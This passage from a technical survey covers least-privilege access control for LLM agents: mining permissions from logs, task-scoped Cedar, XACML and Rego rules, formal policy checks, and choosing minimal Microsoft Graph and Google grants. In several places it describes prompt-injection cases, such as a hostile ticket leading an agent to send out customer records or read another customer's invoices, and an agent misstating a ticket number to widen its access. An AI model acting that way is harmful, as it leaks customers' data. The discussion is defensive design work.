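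Suppose the example company runs all of its agents under one account. Every day, the agents summarise tickets, send invoice reminders and answer billing tickets, which requires permissions a, b, c and d. On the 28th of each month, one of them exports payroll, which requires e and f. On 20 April, someone used the account to delete duplicate records, a task nobody will need to repeat. On 15 June, the company replaces the account's permissions with the ones recorded in its log.

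| Recording up to 14 June | Permissions granted | Payroll export on 28 June | Surplus over the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | a, b, c, d | fails | 0 permission-days |
| 30 days | a to f | works | 58 permission-days |
| 90 days | a to f, and deletion | works | 88 permission-days |

The last column counts the days when no task needs a given permission, summed over the permissions. Payroll needs e and f on only one day in 30, so each adds 29 days to the total, and deletion adds another 30.

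A two-week recording that began on a random day would include the payroll export about 47% of the time (14/30). The other 53% of the time, the export would fail when it was next due. This failure would barely affect the usual scores. If the account makes 200 ordinary requests a day and the payroll export takes two requests a month, the two-week policy allows 6,000 of the month's 6,002 requests, or 99.97%.

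After the failure, the company will probably add e and f permanently. AWS warns against expanding an agent's permissions after errors without checking whether the access is legitimate, and then never revoking them. Here the access is legitimate, but the account also holds it on the 29 days when it isn't needed. No recording length avoids this, because the policy applies to the whole account. The company could allow e and f only around the 28th. A method such as Unicorn could in principle learn that condition, though it would need several months of data to detect that the date repeats. A rule that allows e and f only during a payroll task would be better still.

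With ordinary software, a company could read the code to see which permissions a program needs, instead of waiting for rare events to appear in the logs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) does this for small cloud programs, because logs miss code that hasn't run yet. Reading the code is less informative for an LLM agent, since it shows which tools the agent could call, but which ones it does call depends on the model's output.

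### Checking the rules

Mining algorithms make enough mistakes that someone has to review the rules they produce. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) cites earlier researchers who concluded that no mining algorithm produces a completely accurate policy. But the people who know whether a rule is right, such as department heads, often can't read it.

*Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) presents LANTERN, a tool that learns attribute-based rules from a company's logs. A language model writes code to read the log files, an improved version of Xu and Stoller's algorithm finds the rules, and a model then explains them in plain English.

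On synthetic logs from an attribute-based policy, the rules covered every logged permission once the log had 600 to 800 entries. Kumar and colleagues also simulated an older system with 74 users and a separate access list for each of 60 files or other objects. Coverage there levelled off at 80% to 89%. They argue that the remaining permissions were individual exceptions, which the rules should leave out. Leaving them out may be right for a new policy, but anyone who relied on one of those exceptions would lose access.

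Coverage also doesn't measure over-grants, since a rule that allows everything covers the whole log. In one series of tests, the number of rules fell from 10 to two as the log grew from 2,000 entries to 10,000. The rules may have become more concise, as Kumar and colleagues observe in other tests, or they may have become too broad.

A second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared the English explanations with the rules and rated their accuracy between 90% and 99.8%. The lowest score was for a set of only three rules, because the explanation had merged two rules that overlapped. Such an error could be serious, because the manager approves the English text while the system enforces the rules.

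Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the log directly to a language model and asking for rules. Coverage fell sharply when the log had more than about 500 entries, and the model timed out at 5,000. Their tool used a 2025 version of Google's Gemini, and newer models can probably handle longer logs.

### Which attributes an agent's task would need

To produce task-scoped rules, a miner needs attributes that describe the task. Xu and Stoller define a log entry as a user, a resource, an operation and a time. If an agent is summarising a customer's tickets, such an entry omits most of what makes a request appropriate.

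| What the rule needs to know | What an ordinary log records | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the task | Nothing, or the program's name | Workflow or task template |
| Customer the task concerns | The record the agent opened | Ticket system |
| Ticket number | Nothing, unless the agent opened the ticket | Ticket system |
| Person who requested the work | Often a shared service account | Delegated token |
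| Whether the task is still open | The time of the request | Status of the ticket |

Ordinary logs lack these attributes mainly because the system that writes the log never receives them. AWS describes how to pass some of this information along by attaching tags to the temporary credentials an agent uses for a single call. If a company puts the purpose, customer and ticket number in those tags and copies the tags into its logs, a rule miner can use them.

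Some miners would still make poor use of task attributes. Sanders and Yue build rules from fixed attribute values and remove attributes whose values differ in almost every entry, which might include ticket numbers. Removing them is sensible because a rule about ticket 4812 is useless once that ticket is closed. The useful rule compares two attributes, letting the agent open a customer record if the record belongs to the customer in the task.

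Xu and Stoller's constraints can express that comparison, but their method attaches attributes to users and resources, and an agent's account stays the same while its tasks change. Sanders and Yue object more generally that a user may be allowed to perform an operation on a resource at one time but not at another. A company could get around this by treating each run of the agent as a separate user, with its own purpose and customer as attributes. The algorithm could then generalise from one run that opened one customer's record to the rule that the customers must match, as it did with Ana's region.

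Karimi and colleagues' method has session attributes, which fit a task more naturally, and it can compare attributes. But it adds a condition to a rule only if the condition is clearly more common in one group of requests than in the whole log, by at least 0.2 in their experiments. Suppose the agent opens the right customer's records in 90% of all logged requests. No group's share can be more than 0.1 higher, so the method would leave the condition out. It is less likely to learn this restriction the more consistently the agent has followed it.

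When an agent takes on a new kind of task, it may make requests that no rule matches. According to *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, most mined policies refuse such requests and have no option to abstain. For an agent, it would often be more useful to pass the request to a person.

### Logs from agents with too much access

Even with the right attributes, a miner can turn an agent's unnecessary actions into permissions. Suppose an agent summarises tickets 100 times while holding all of Ana's permissions. It looks at invoices in 30 runs, but needs them only for the five tickets about billing disputes.

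Sanders and Yue's algorithm continues until it has covered every log entry, so it would have to allow all 30 runs to read invoices. If nothing in the log distinguishes those runs from the others, its rule allows invoice reading for every summary. On the next 100 similar tasks, this rule produces 95 over-grants and no under-grants. If the company instead discards invoice reading as noise, it gets no over-grants but five under-grants. Recording each ticket's category would help only partly, because 25 of the 30 runs that read invoices had nothing to do with billing, and a rule that covers them would still be too broad.

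Filtering by frequency doesn't solve this. Xu and Stoller suggest treating rarely used permissions as possible mistakes, but the monthly payroll export is necessary and happens less often than the unnecessary invoice reading. Luo and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, showed that call frequencies have the same weakness in real agent traces, although it produced roles rather than attribute-based rules.

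Refused requests are even less reliable as evidence. Sanders and Yue count each one as an under-grant, which is reasonable for employees, who mostly ask for access because their work requires it. But an agent may ask because an attacker used a ticket to instruct it to email the customer's record to a stranger. If the company automatically updates its policy from such logs, repeated attempts could eventually give the agent the permission the attacker wanted.

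The log may also go out of date when the company changes the model behind the agent, because the new model may do the same task through different steps. Before using an old log to restrict a new model, the company would have to rerun a sample of tasks under the mined rules and check which ones still succeed.

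## Writing task-scoped rules in attribute-based policy languages

When logs are too thin or too misleading to learn from, a company can write the rule itself. In the invented company, the rule for answering a billing ticket (T4) is that the agent may read invoices and tickets only for the customer named in that ticket. Attribute-based languages can express this easily. It is harder to make sure that no other rule undoes it and that the system correctly identifies which ticket the agent is working on.

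### One request through an ABAC system

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) describes the ABAC model in general terms. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (OASIS, 2026) gives the usual names for the parts of an ABAC system. ACAL is a draft of the model for the next version of XACML, a long-established policy language from the standards body OASIS.

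Suppose run 71 of an agent is answering ticket 4812, from a customer called Harlow, and calls a tool to read invoice 77.

1. The enforcement point, such as a gateway between the agent and the billing system, holds the call and asks for a decision.
2. A context handler puts the request into a standard form and collects attributes from information points. The workflow system supplies the fact that run 71 is answering ticket 4812. The ticket system supplies the ticket's status and customer, and the billing system supplies the invoice's customer.
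3. The decision point evaluates the rules against these attributes and returns an answer.
4. The enforcement point forwards the call or refuses it.

In XACML, the answer to an access request can be Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule matched) or Indeterminate (an error occurred). The answer can also come with an obligation. In one of OASIS's examples, a doctor may change a patient's record provided the system emails the patient. An enforcement point that can't carry out an obligation must refuse access.

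Because the decision point uses fresh attributes for each request, the agent's access can end when the ticket closes, without an administrator revoking anything. This meets most of the requirements of a task-scoped permission set, but invoices the agent has already read can remain in its working memory.

### The rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS, which Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe in detail. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids. It names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource, and can add conditions. The T4 rule looks like this:

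```
permit (
    principal is TicketRun,
    action in [Action::"ReadInvoice", Action::"ReadTicket"],
    resource
)
when {
    principal.purpose == "answer billing ticket" &&
    principal.ticket.isOpen &&
    resource.customer == principal.ticket.customer
};
```

The principal is one run of the agent, working on one ticket, as suggested earlier for mined rules. A separate schema declares that every run has a purpose and a ticket, and that tickets and invoices have a customer.

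When run 71 requests to read invoice 77, the principal and action match, the purpose is right, ticket 4812 is open, and both customers are Harlow. The rule is satisfied, so Cedar allows the request. When the run requests invoice 78, which belongs to a customer called Brandt, the last condition is false. No other rule permits the request, so Cedar denies it. This default denial also stops the run from sending email, which the rule doesn't mention.

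However, the rule doesn't express the word "only". Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule is satisfied, so permit rules add up. Suppose the company puts agent runs in its Support team, so that they inherit the team's role, and an older rule lets Support read every invoice and ticket. Run 71 can then read Brandt's invoice, although the T4 rule hasn't changed. To restore the "only", the company needs an explicit prohibition:

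```
forbid (
    principal is TicketRun,
    action in [Action::"ReadInvoice", Action::"ReadTicket"],
    resource
)
unless {
    principal.ticket.isOpen &&
    resource.customer == principal.ticket.customer
};
```

In Cedar, a satisfied forbid rule overrides every permit rule, whatever order they come in.

| Request by run 71 | T4 rule alone | With the Support rule added | With the prohibition as well |
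|---|---|---|---|
| Read Harlow's invoice | allow | allow | allow |
| Read Brandt's invoice | deny | allow | deny |
| Send external email | deny | deny | deny |

A company that already grants access through roles will probably need both kinds of rule, since its agents may match broad permit rules written for employees.

The prohibition can fail when data are missing, because Cedar ignores any policy that raises an error during evaluation (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). If the ticket system is down and run 71 arrives without its ticket attribute, Cedar skips both rules above. The Support rule still applies, so the run can read every invoice. Cedar's validator catches rules that refer to attributes missing from the schema, but the company must also make sure that the data it supplies match the schema. Keeping agent runs out of the Support team would be safer, because the same failure would then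 lead to a refusal.

### The same rule in XACML and Rego

OASIS is splitting XACML into ACAL, which defines the model without any particular syntax, and *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), which defines how to write it in XML. Both drafts date from 18 February 2026. OASIS's *Help Guide the Next Generation of XACML* says the committee will also define JSON and YAML forms, partly to make the language accessible to more people.

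That seems overdue, since ACAL's simplest example, a single rule that lets anyone with a certain email domain do anything, takes about 25 lines of XML. The T4 policy would contain a Permit rule and a Deny rule with the same conditions as in Cedar, but it would be much longer.

XACML also lets the author decide how to resolve conflicts between rules by choosing a combining algorithm for each policy. Under "deny-overrides", the T4 prohibition would override the Support rule, as it does in Cedar. Under "permit-overrides", the Support rule would take precedence and the agent could read Brandt's invoice. Under "first-applicable", the result would depend on which rule came first. A reviewer therefore can't tell what a set of XACML rules allows without checking which algorithm combines them.

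Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a decision engine that works with infrastructure tools such as Kubernetes and Terraform. It has no built-in permit or forbid rules, so the author builds them:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    permitted
    not prohibited
}
```

The author then defines "permitted" with the T4 conditions and "prohibited" with the exception. The wording of "prohibited" affects what happens when the ticket is missing. If it means that the two customers differ, Rego cannot complete the comparison, so the prohibition doesn't hold and a broad permission would let the request through. If it means "not the same customer", with "same customer" as a separate rule, the request is refused.

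| | Cedar | XACML 4.0 draft | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule applies | Deny | NotApplicable, which a cautious enforcement point treats as a refusal | The default that the author wrote |
| A permission and a prohibition both apply | The prohibition wins | The chosen combining algorithm decides | The author's logic decides |
| A prohibition can't be evaluated | Cedar skips it | Indeterminate, under deny-overrides with a matching permission | Depends on how the author wrote it |

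Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications. The speed difference hardly matters for agents, since a language model usually takes far longer to choose a call than any of these engines takes to check it.

### Proving that a new version grants nothing extra

Cedar's stronger advantage is that software can prove things about its policies. Write allowed(P) for the set of all requests that policy P allows. A new version grants nothing extra if

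allowed(new) ⊆ allowed(old).

Testing can only check this for the requests in the test set. Cedar's symbolic compiler translates both versions into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The solver searches for any request, with any attributes, that the new version allows and the old one refuses. If none exists, the solver proves the inclusion. Otherwise, it returns an example.

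Suppose agents keep failing because customers close their tickets early, and a developer removes the "isOpen" condition from both T4 rules. The solver would return a request in which a run reads its customer's invoice after the ticket has closed, and the developer could then make a deliberate choice about whether to allow it. In Cutler and colleagues' examples, encoding and solving such a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

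The same check works against a role ceiling. The company writes the ceiling as a Cedar policy and proves that the task rules stay inside it. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, also use the reverse check, which they call a floor:

- ceiling: allowed(P) ⊆ C, so the policy allows nothing outside C;
- floor: F ⊆ allowed(P), so the policy allows everything in F.

If C and F both describe exactly what a task needs, the first check rules out over-grants and the second rules out under-grants. But someone still has to supply that description, and a new version that passes the inclusion test may be just as overbroad as the old one.

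Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar for this kind of analysis, and they believe no earlier authorization language had an encoding that is both exact and always decidable. Researchers have built analysers for XACML since at least 2005, and AWS has an analyser called Zelkova for its own cloud policies. But XACML lets companies add their own functions and combining algorithms, which an analyser can't handle unless somebody models them.

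Rego authors rely more on tests. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts a Rego policy as correct only if it compiles, passes a style checker, allows the requests in one set of tests and refuses those in another. The developer's change above would pass if none of the tests included a closed ticket.

### The attribute that states the task

A proof of this kind cannot show that run 71 is answering ticket 4812. The rule does not verify the run's ticket attribute, so whoever can set it controls the agent's access.

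The worst choice is to let the agent set the task attribute, for instance by including a ticket number in each tool call. Suppose the company has 1,000 customers, 40 of whom have an open billing ticket. With the ticket fixed at 4812, the agent can read one customer's invoices. If it can name any open billing ticket, it can read the invoices of all 40 customers, and if it can also open tickets, it can read those of all 1,000. An attacker could cause these extra reads by writing in a ticket that the problem is related to another customer's. The decision point would still apply the rule correctly, and each read would be logged with a plausible purpose.

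The attribute should therefore come from the system that assigned the work. When the workflow system gives ticket 4812 to a new run, it can sign a short statement linking the two, and the decision point can check the signature and look up the customer itself. XACML supports part of this, since each attribute can include the name of its issuer. In one of OASIS's examples, the hospital's domain is listed as the issuer of a doctor's role and staff number. A rule can require a particular issuer, but the system must still verify where the attribute came from, because the issuer's name is only text.

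Even with a trustworthy workflow system, an agent can leak data if the ticket names the wrong customer. If customers open tickets through a web form that accepts any company name, an attacker can open one as Brandt. The task attribute will correctly match the ticket, so the agent will read Brandt's invoices and may send the details to the attacker. The ticket's customer has to come from a login or some other check of who sent it.

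An attribute can also be accurate but too broad. If Harlow asks about one invoice, the T4 rule still lets the agent read every invoice Harlow has received. The company could add an invoice number to the task, but many customers won't give one, and the agent may have to look through several invoices to find the right one.

The idea of tying permissions to tasks long predates LLM agents. *Towards a task-based paradigm for flexible and adaptable access control* (Thomas and Sandhu, 1993) argued that access control for distributed applications should move beyond individual subjects and objects. *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (Thomas and Sandhu, 1997) developed this into a family of models in which the system activates permissions as a task progresses and deactivates them when they are no longer appropriate.

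TBAC manages permissions as part of running the task, whereas ABAC separates the two and its decision point depends on another system to keep the task attribute up to date. TBAC also suits work with predefined steps, such as approving a payment, but an LLM agent chooses its own steps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that agents need task-specific policies but that nobody can write them beforehand, because "there is no app developer and there is no app". This is only partly true for T4. Nobody knows in which order the agent will read the records, but the company knows when the ticket opens, when it closes and whose it is, which is all the rule needs.

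### Policy layers built for agents

AWS now sells an enforcement point for agents, a gateway that intercepts their tool calls and checks each one against Cedar rules before the tool runs. AWS announced a preview in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and a full release in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The check runs outside the agent's code, so the agent can't override it, but it covers only calls that go through the gateway.

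According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the rules can use the user's identity and the inputs of the tool call. The agent writes those inputs, which is sometimes harmless. A sample rule in Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent*, a consultancy's blog post, lets users with the role "refund-agent" issue refunds of less than 200. The agent gains nothing by misstating the amount, because the tool refunds whatever amount it states. But the agent could gain by misstating a ticket number, because the number justifies reading an invoice without affecting which invoice the tool reads. For T4, the company should therefore put the ticket in the verified identity rather than the tool's inputs.

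The refund rule also wouldn't stop an agent from issuing four refunds of 150. AWS supports a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can depend on what has already happened in the session. For example, they can keep a running total under a budget or require an approval before a transfer.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a tool that makes more use of history. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which. Before each action, it evaluates rules written in Datalog, a logic language for databases. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. As in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission.

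After the TechCorp experiment, Noyan suggested checking for prohibited combinations like this one while the agent works. Palumbo and colleagues tested a similar approach with FORGE. Without FORGE, an agent told to keep data confidential still sent secret files to an attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent none and completed the harmless version of the task every time. The result supports checking combinations at the moment of use, though it comes from one scenario with a small 2025 model.

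A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the text the agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Every defence in the table also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defence | Tasks completed when not attacked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model chooses the allowed tools from the request | 73.4% | 3.1% |
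| FORGE, with rules on what the user asked for and where the action's target came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, with rules on everything the agent has seen | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strictest rules block any consequential action once the agent has read something untrusted. They would make many T4 tasks impossible, since answering a ticket starts with reading what an outsider wrote. The less strict version stops nearly as many attacks and lets the agent finish almost twice as many tasks, though it still lowers the task completion rate by about 21 percentage points.

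Rules don't always reduce the number of completed tasks. On an airline customer service benchmark, three newer models succeeded in 81.5% of trials with FORGE and 74.7% without it. When FORGE blocks an action, it gives the reason, so the agent can correct the action and try again. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the rules came from the same written policy that the benchmark expects agents to follow.

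FORGE also shows how to protect an attribute from the agent. The agent's software passes on a credential, such as a certificate or token, and the policy engine verifies it before deriving the user's identity and roles. A T4 rule could similarly take the ticket number from the recorded message that started the run instead of from anything the agent wrote later.

Palumbo and colleagues list as a limitation that somebody must set the policy before the agent starts, and they call the verified writing of task-specific policies an open problem. For foreseeable kinds of work, a fixed policy may be enough. The T4 rule never changes, but it gives each run different access because each run has a different ticket. An unforeseen request needs new rules. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a defence that writes them from the user's request and the tools' descriptions. For each tool, a model sets out what the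 agent may do with it, and whether it may do so now, after approval or never. If a tool's rule is missing or malformed, the agent must ask the user before using it. This guards against incomplete output, but not against a well-formed rule that allows too much.

Rules added later can also widen access by accident, as the Support rule did in Cedar. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) presents MAPL, a policy language for agents that prevents this by design. A team's policy extends its department's, which extends the company's, and the agent receives only what all of them allow, so each level can narrow the access set above it but never widen it. A role ceiling would fit naturally at the department level, with the task's rules beneath it.

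### Translating written policy into rules

Most companies keep their access policies in English, and many people who know them can't write Cedar. AWS's gateway converts plain-English rules into Cedar, and several research groups have measured how well language models do this. When the schema is given, the strongest models tested almost always produce valid Cedar, but the rule is correct much less often. The task is harder when the model must also write the schema. In tests by Vatsa and colleagues, GPT-5.5 produced a valid schema and policy at the first attempt for only 155 of 221 tasks.

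Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example of a typical mistake. Under the written policy, finance managers may pay invoices only in working hours. Each invoice must also have approval, except when the manager is on the company network. A request needs to match only one permit rule, so writing the network exception as a separate permit rule, though natural, could let managers on the company network pay invoices at night.

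They gave models 375 written requirements, each with a schema, and checked the resulting policies against upper limits on what they could allow, minimums they had to allow, and other tests. GPT-6 Astra produced valid Cedar for 98% of the requirements, but its policies passed every check for only a third. Vatsa and colleagues, from the same university, instead required each policy to allow exactly the same requests as a reference policy.

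| Test | Method | Fully correct policies |
|---|---|---|
| 375 requirements, all checks passed | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 33.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5, one attempt | 30.7% |
| | Small open model, after training | 46.9% |
| 200 requirements, equivalent to the reference | GPT-6-Luna, written directly | 66.0% |
| | GPT-6-Luna, with AutoCedar | 89.0% |

The two tests use different requirements and different standards of correctness, so the gap between 34% and 66% is weak evidence about the models. In the first test, GPT-6 Astra passed an average of about 71% of the checks for each requirement, which suggests that many failed policies were partly right. Newer models may do better. All the requirements were synthetic, and Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are more explicit than real documents.

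AutoCedar improves on direct writing by separating what the policy should mean from how to write it. A model first breaks the text into small conditions, each linked to a sentence, and a reviewer approves them one at a time. From the approved conditions, the software calculates floors and ceilings on what the policy may allow. The model then writes the policy, and whenever a check fails, it is given an example of a wrongly decided request and told whether to tighten or loosen the rule. Zhou and colleagues found that this kind of feedback, which shows the failed checks with examples, raised a small model's success rate from 43% to 64%. Telling the model only that it had failed raised the rate by just two points.

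AutoCedar didn't finish three of the 200 cases, and in 19 others it produced a policy that differed from the reference. All 19 policies passed every check because the checks themselves were wrong. In 17 of these cases, the floor required the policy to allow something that the reference denied, so the verifier proved that the policy matched a target that granted too much access.

The reviewer can be a person or another model, but Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers. In their example, a musician wants to let band members download an album. If the schema records only that a user is a "band member", members of any band can download it. The reviewer would have to notice this mistake, because no later check will detect it. The same could happen with T4 if the schema recorded that an agent "handles billing tickets" but not which ticket.

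AWS's gateway checks converted rules for general faults, such as being too permissive or containing a condition that can never be true. Vatsa and colleagues point out that these checks don't compare a rule with an approved statement of each requirement. Other methods check rules against their source. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) turns each extracted rule back into an English sentence, uses a separate model call to check whether the original text supports it, and sends any doubtful rules to a person. Palumbo and colleagues check for requirements without a rule and for rules without a requirement.

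A company may get better results by training a model on its own rules. Zhou and colleagues' small model solved 8% of the cases for one synthetic organisation before training on 1,024 verified examples from it, and 95% afterwards. This is close to the easiest case, because the organisation had a single schema and six actions. Few companies already have a thousand verified examples, but they could generate them in the same way.

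Better translation won't help where the text is ambiguous. The T4 sentence doesn't specify whether the agent may read Harlow's closed tickets. The Cedar rule allows it, because "isOpen" applies only to the ticket the agent is answering. A support manager might want that, since old tickets often explain new ones, or might object that some contain medical details or complaints about staff. With AutoCedar, a reviewer checks whether a list of permitted cases is complete, but a model that translates the sentence directly has to pick one reading without that check.

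## When the available permissions are broader than the task

Mining and rule-writing both work with the permissions that applications offer. If an application has no permission as narrow as the task, the agent must either receive too much access or fail. Counting permissions can hide this problem. In the invented company, an agent that answers a billing ticket (T4) with permissions b and c scores 1 on both coverage and tightness. But if the company has 1,000 customers, b lets the agent read all of their invoices, although the ticket concerns only one customer.

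The Cedar rule for T4 avoided this because a gateway checked whose invoice the agent wanted before the request reached the billing system. The billing system may still accept any request with the right permission. If it does, anyone who obtains the agent's token and bypasses the gateway can do everything the permission allows.

### How a permission can be too broad

Microsoft Graph permission names consist of a resource, an operation and sometimes a constraint, according to Microsoft. For instance, Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy lets a program manage only the applications that it created or owns. A permission can be too broad in any of these parts.

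User.ReadWrite.All allows more operations than an agent needs to set up accounts for new staff, because it also lets the agent change and delete existing accounts. In August, Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) reported that Microsoft had added a permission that only allows creating accounts.

A permission can also cover too many types of resource. A group in a company's directory may contain people, devices, applications and other groups, and a program needs a separate permission to read the details of each type. Microsoft mentions Directory.Read.All as a single alternative to these permissions. An agent that has it but needs only people's names can also read about every device and application.

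Finally, a permission can cover too many records. An agent that summarises one contract needs one file, but Files.Read.All, granted as an application permission, lets it read any file in the organisation. The delegated version covers only the files the signed-in user can open, which may still be thousands.

One broad permission can cause a large share of the excess access in an otherwise narrow system. Noyan trained a classifier to predict which of 15 permissions each task needs at TechCorp, an invented company. Permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the classifier's unnecessary grants, and 34% when weighted by risk. Noyan attributes this mostly to the permission's breadth, since it covers both harmless and sensitive data, and proposes splitting it by sensitivity.

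Nobody has tested the split, partly because TechCorp's sensitivity labels were too unreliable to use. It could make a mistaken grant less harmful, but it would not prevent the over-grants, since those tasks didn't need the database at all. The split might matter more for tasks that do need the database. Noyan counts their grants as correct, whatever other data the permission opens.

### Tasks with several minimal grants

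Broad permissions also make it unclear what least privilege requires. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xin Xu, October 2026) tested this on Microsoft's table of 919 Graph permissions and Google's table of 23,852 operations across 517 APIs.

Write ops(s) for the operations that permission s allows. A grant F is a set of permissions, and it allows

ops(F) = the union of ops(s) over every s in F.

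A task T is a set of operations, and a grant F is sufficient for T if T ⊆ ops(F). One grant is smaller than another if the operations it allows are a strict subset of the other's. A sufficient grant is minimal if no smaller grant is sufficient.

Comparing permissions by the operations they allow is more accurate than comparing them by name. For example, Google's advertising service has the permissions "adsense" and "adsense.readonly". Compared by name, they are just two different labels, but the full permission includes every operation the read-only one allows, so the read-only grant is smaller.

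To find the minimal grants, Xu lists the permissions that would allow each operation in the task. Suppose the invented company bought software that offered only three permissions:

| Permission | Operations it allows |
|---|---|
| Read everything | read invoices, read tickets, read customer records, read payroll |
| Manage invoices | read invoices, change invoices |
| Manage tickets | read tickets, close tickets |

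T4 has to read invoices and tickets. Either "Read everything" or "Manage invoices" lets it read invoices, and either "Read everything" or "Manage tickets" lets it read tickets. A sufficient grant must include at least one permission from each pair, which makes it what mathematicians call a hitting set. The minimal sufficient grants are "Read everything" alone and the two "Manage" permissions together.

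Each of these grants allows two operations that T4 doesn't need. The first grant exposes customer records and payroll, while the second lets the agent change invoices and close tickets. Neither set of operations contains the other, so neither grant is smaller under the definition.

Xu breaks down how often this happens by the kind of access:

| Table and kind of access | Tasks | Share with several minimal grants |
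|---|---|---|
| Graph, on behalf of a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, without a signed-in user | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, on behalf of a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all operations on one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

Google's permissions are finer within each service, which probably explains most of the difference. The same conflicts also recur across tasks, so the 147 affected tasks in the first row come from only 51 distinct sets of alternatives.

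These tasks come from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't show how often a working agent would face such a choice. A Google task consists of every operation on one resource, and a Graph task groups operations whose addresses begin the same way. Few real tasks would use all those operations. This may not matter much for Google, because random sets of two to five operations gave similar rates, between 3.4% and 4.0%. The Graph figures have no comparable check.

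The tables also leave out limits on particular records. Suppose one grant lets an agent read all 500 mailboxes in a company, and another lets it read and send mail from a single mailbox. The first is smaller if only operations count, because it doesn't include sending, but neither grant contains the other once the number of mailboxes counts too. Xu therefore expects more detailed tables to show more of these conflicts.

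### Smaller by which measure?

Two permissions can both be minimal under the definition even when the choice between them looks easy to a person. An agent that has to list and create permission grants in Graph can use Directory.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 355 endpoints, or DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 11. Both are minimal because at least one of the 11 endpoints is not among the 355. Most administrators would presumably choose the narrower one. Microsoft advises using Directory.ReadWrite.All with caution and ranks it as the second most privileged permission for its directory.

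Microsoft rates both grants in this pair, which was mentioned earlier, at level 4 on a scale from 1 to 4. Xu found that among pairs of competing minimal grants, 67% had equal levels for work users and 74% for access without a user. But the levels were also equal for 61% of pairs in which one grant was plainly larger than the other. The rating is therefore too coarse for comparing grants in general, including competing minimal ones.

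Other choices depend on what the company fears more. The table shows two tasks, each with two minimal grants:

| Task | Minimal grant | Operations allowed | Of which change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read details of a BigQuery project | bigquery | 286 | 144 |
| | cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 |
| Manage application registrations in Graph | Application.ReadWrite.All | 243 | 153 |
| | AppRegistration.Create and Directory.Read.All | 297 | 20 |

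BigQuery is Google's data warehouse. The "bigquery" permission gives access to 10 services, while the read-only permission gives access to 27. A company worried about leaks would probably prefer the "bigquery" permission because it exposes less, while one worried about damage would prefer the read-only permission because it allows fewer changes.

A company could put a number on this preference. If an operation that changes something counts as w times as risky as one that only reads, the two grants score

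bigquery: 142 + 144w

cloud-platform.read-only: 504 + 61w

The scores are equal when w is about 4.4. Above that, the read-only grant is safer, and below it, "bigquery" is. The result is rough, since reading a list of project names is far less risky than reading a customer table. Xu also infers which operations change something mainly from the type of web request, which may be why a read-only permission appears to include 61 of them.

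Xu compared competing grants on four measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services, and whether the grant reaches administrative functions. One grant was broader on one measure but narrower on another in 28.7% of Google pairs, and in 15.7% to 23.4% of Graph pairs in the two larger groups.

Comparing two grants therefore often gives a clear choice, even though there is no single minimum. In nearly all of the remaining pairs, which are the majority, one grant is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so a company that accepts these four measures can choose that grant. A person has to decide the rest, and it would help to record which risk they chose to reduce.

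A poor choice of permissions can give a program far more access than it needs. A program can edit a Microsoft Teams channel message with a minimal grant that allows 6 operations or one that allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the figures are 248 and 12,247.

### How well models choose

Xu also tested whether language models choose well among such grants. Six frontier models, each from a different vendor, received 285 Graph tasks. For each task, they saw a shuffled list of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger, and had to pick the one that added the least authority.

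They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but they picked the grant with the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 18.1% of decisions, the chosen grant allowed at least twice as many operations as the narrowest one on the list. A benchmark that checks only whether the grant is minimal would miss nearly all of this excess.

Some of these picks may reflect a reasonable preference for fewer changes over fewer operations. But in 22.1% of decisions, another grant on the list was at least as good on all four measures and better on one, so no weighting of those risks would justify the choice.

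In a separate test in which every option was minimal, the models chose the narrowest grant 54.6% of the time from names alone and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant allowed. With those counts, three of the six models chose the narrowest grant at least 95.9% of the time, while the other three did so at most 76.5% of the time. A company that has the counts doesn't need a model to compare them and can sort the grants with a short program.

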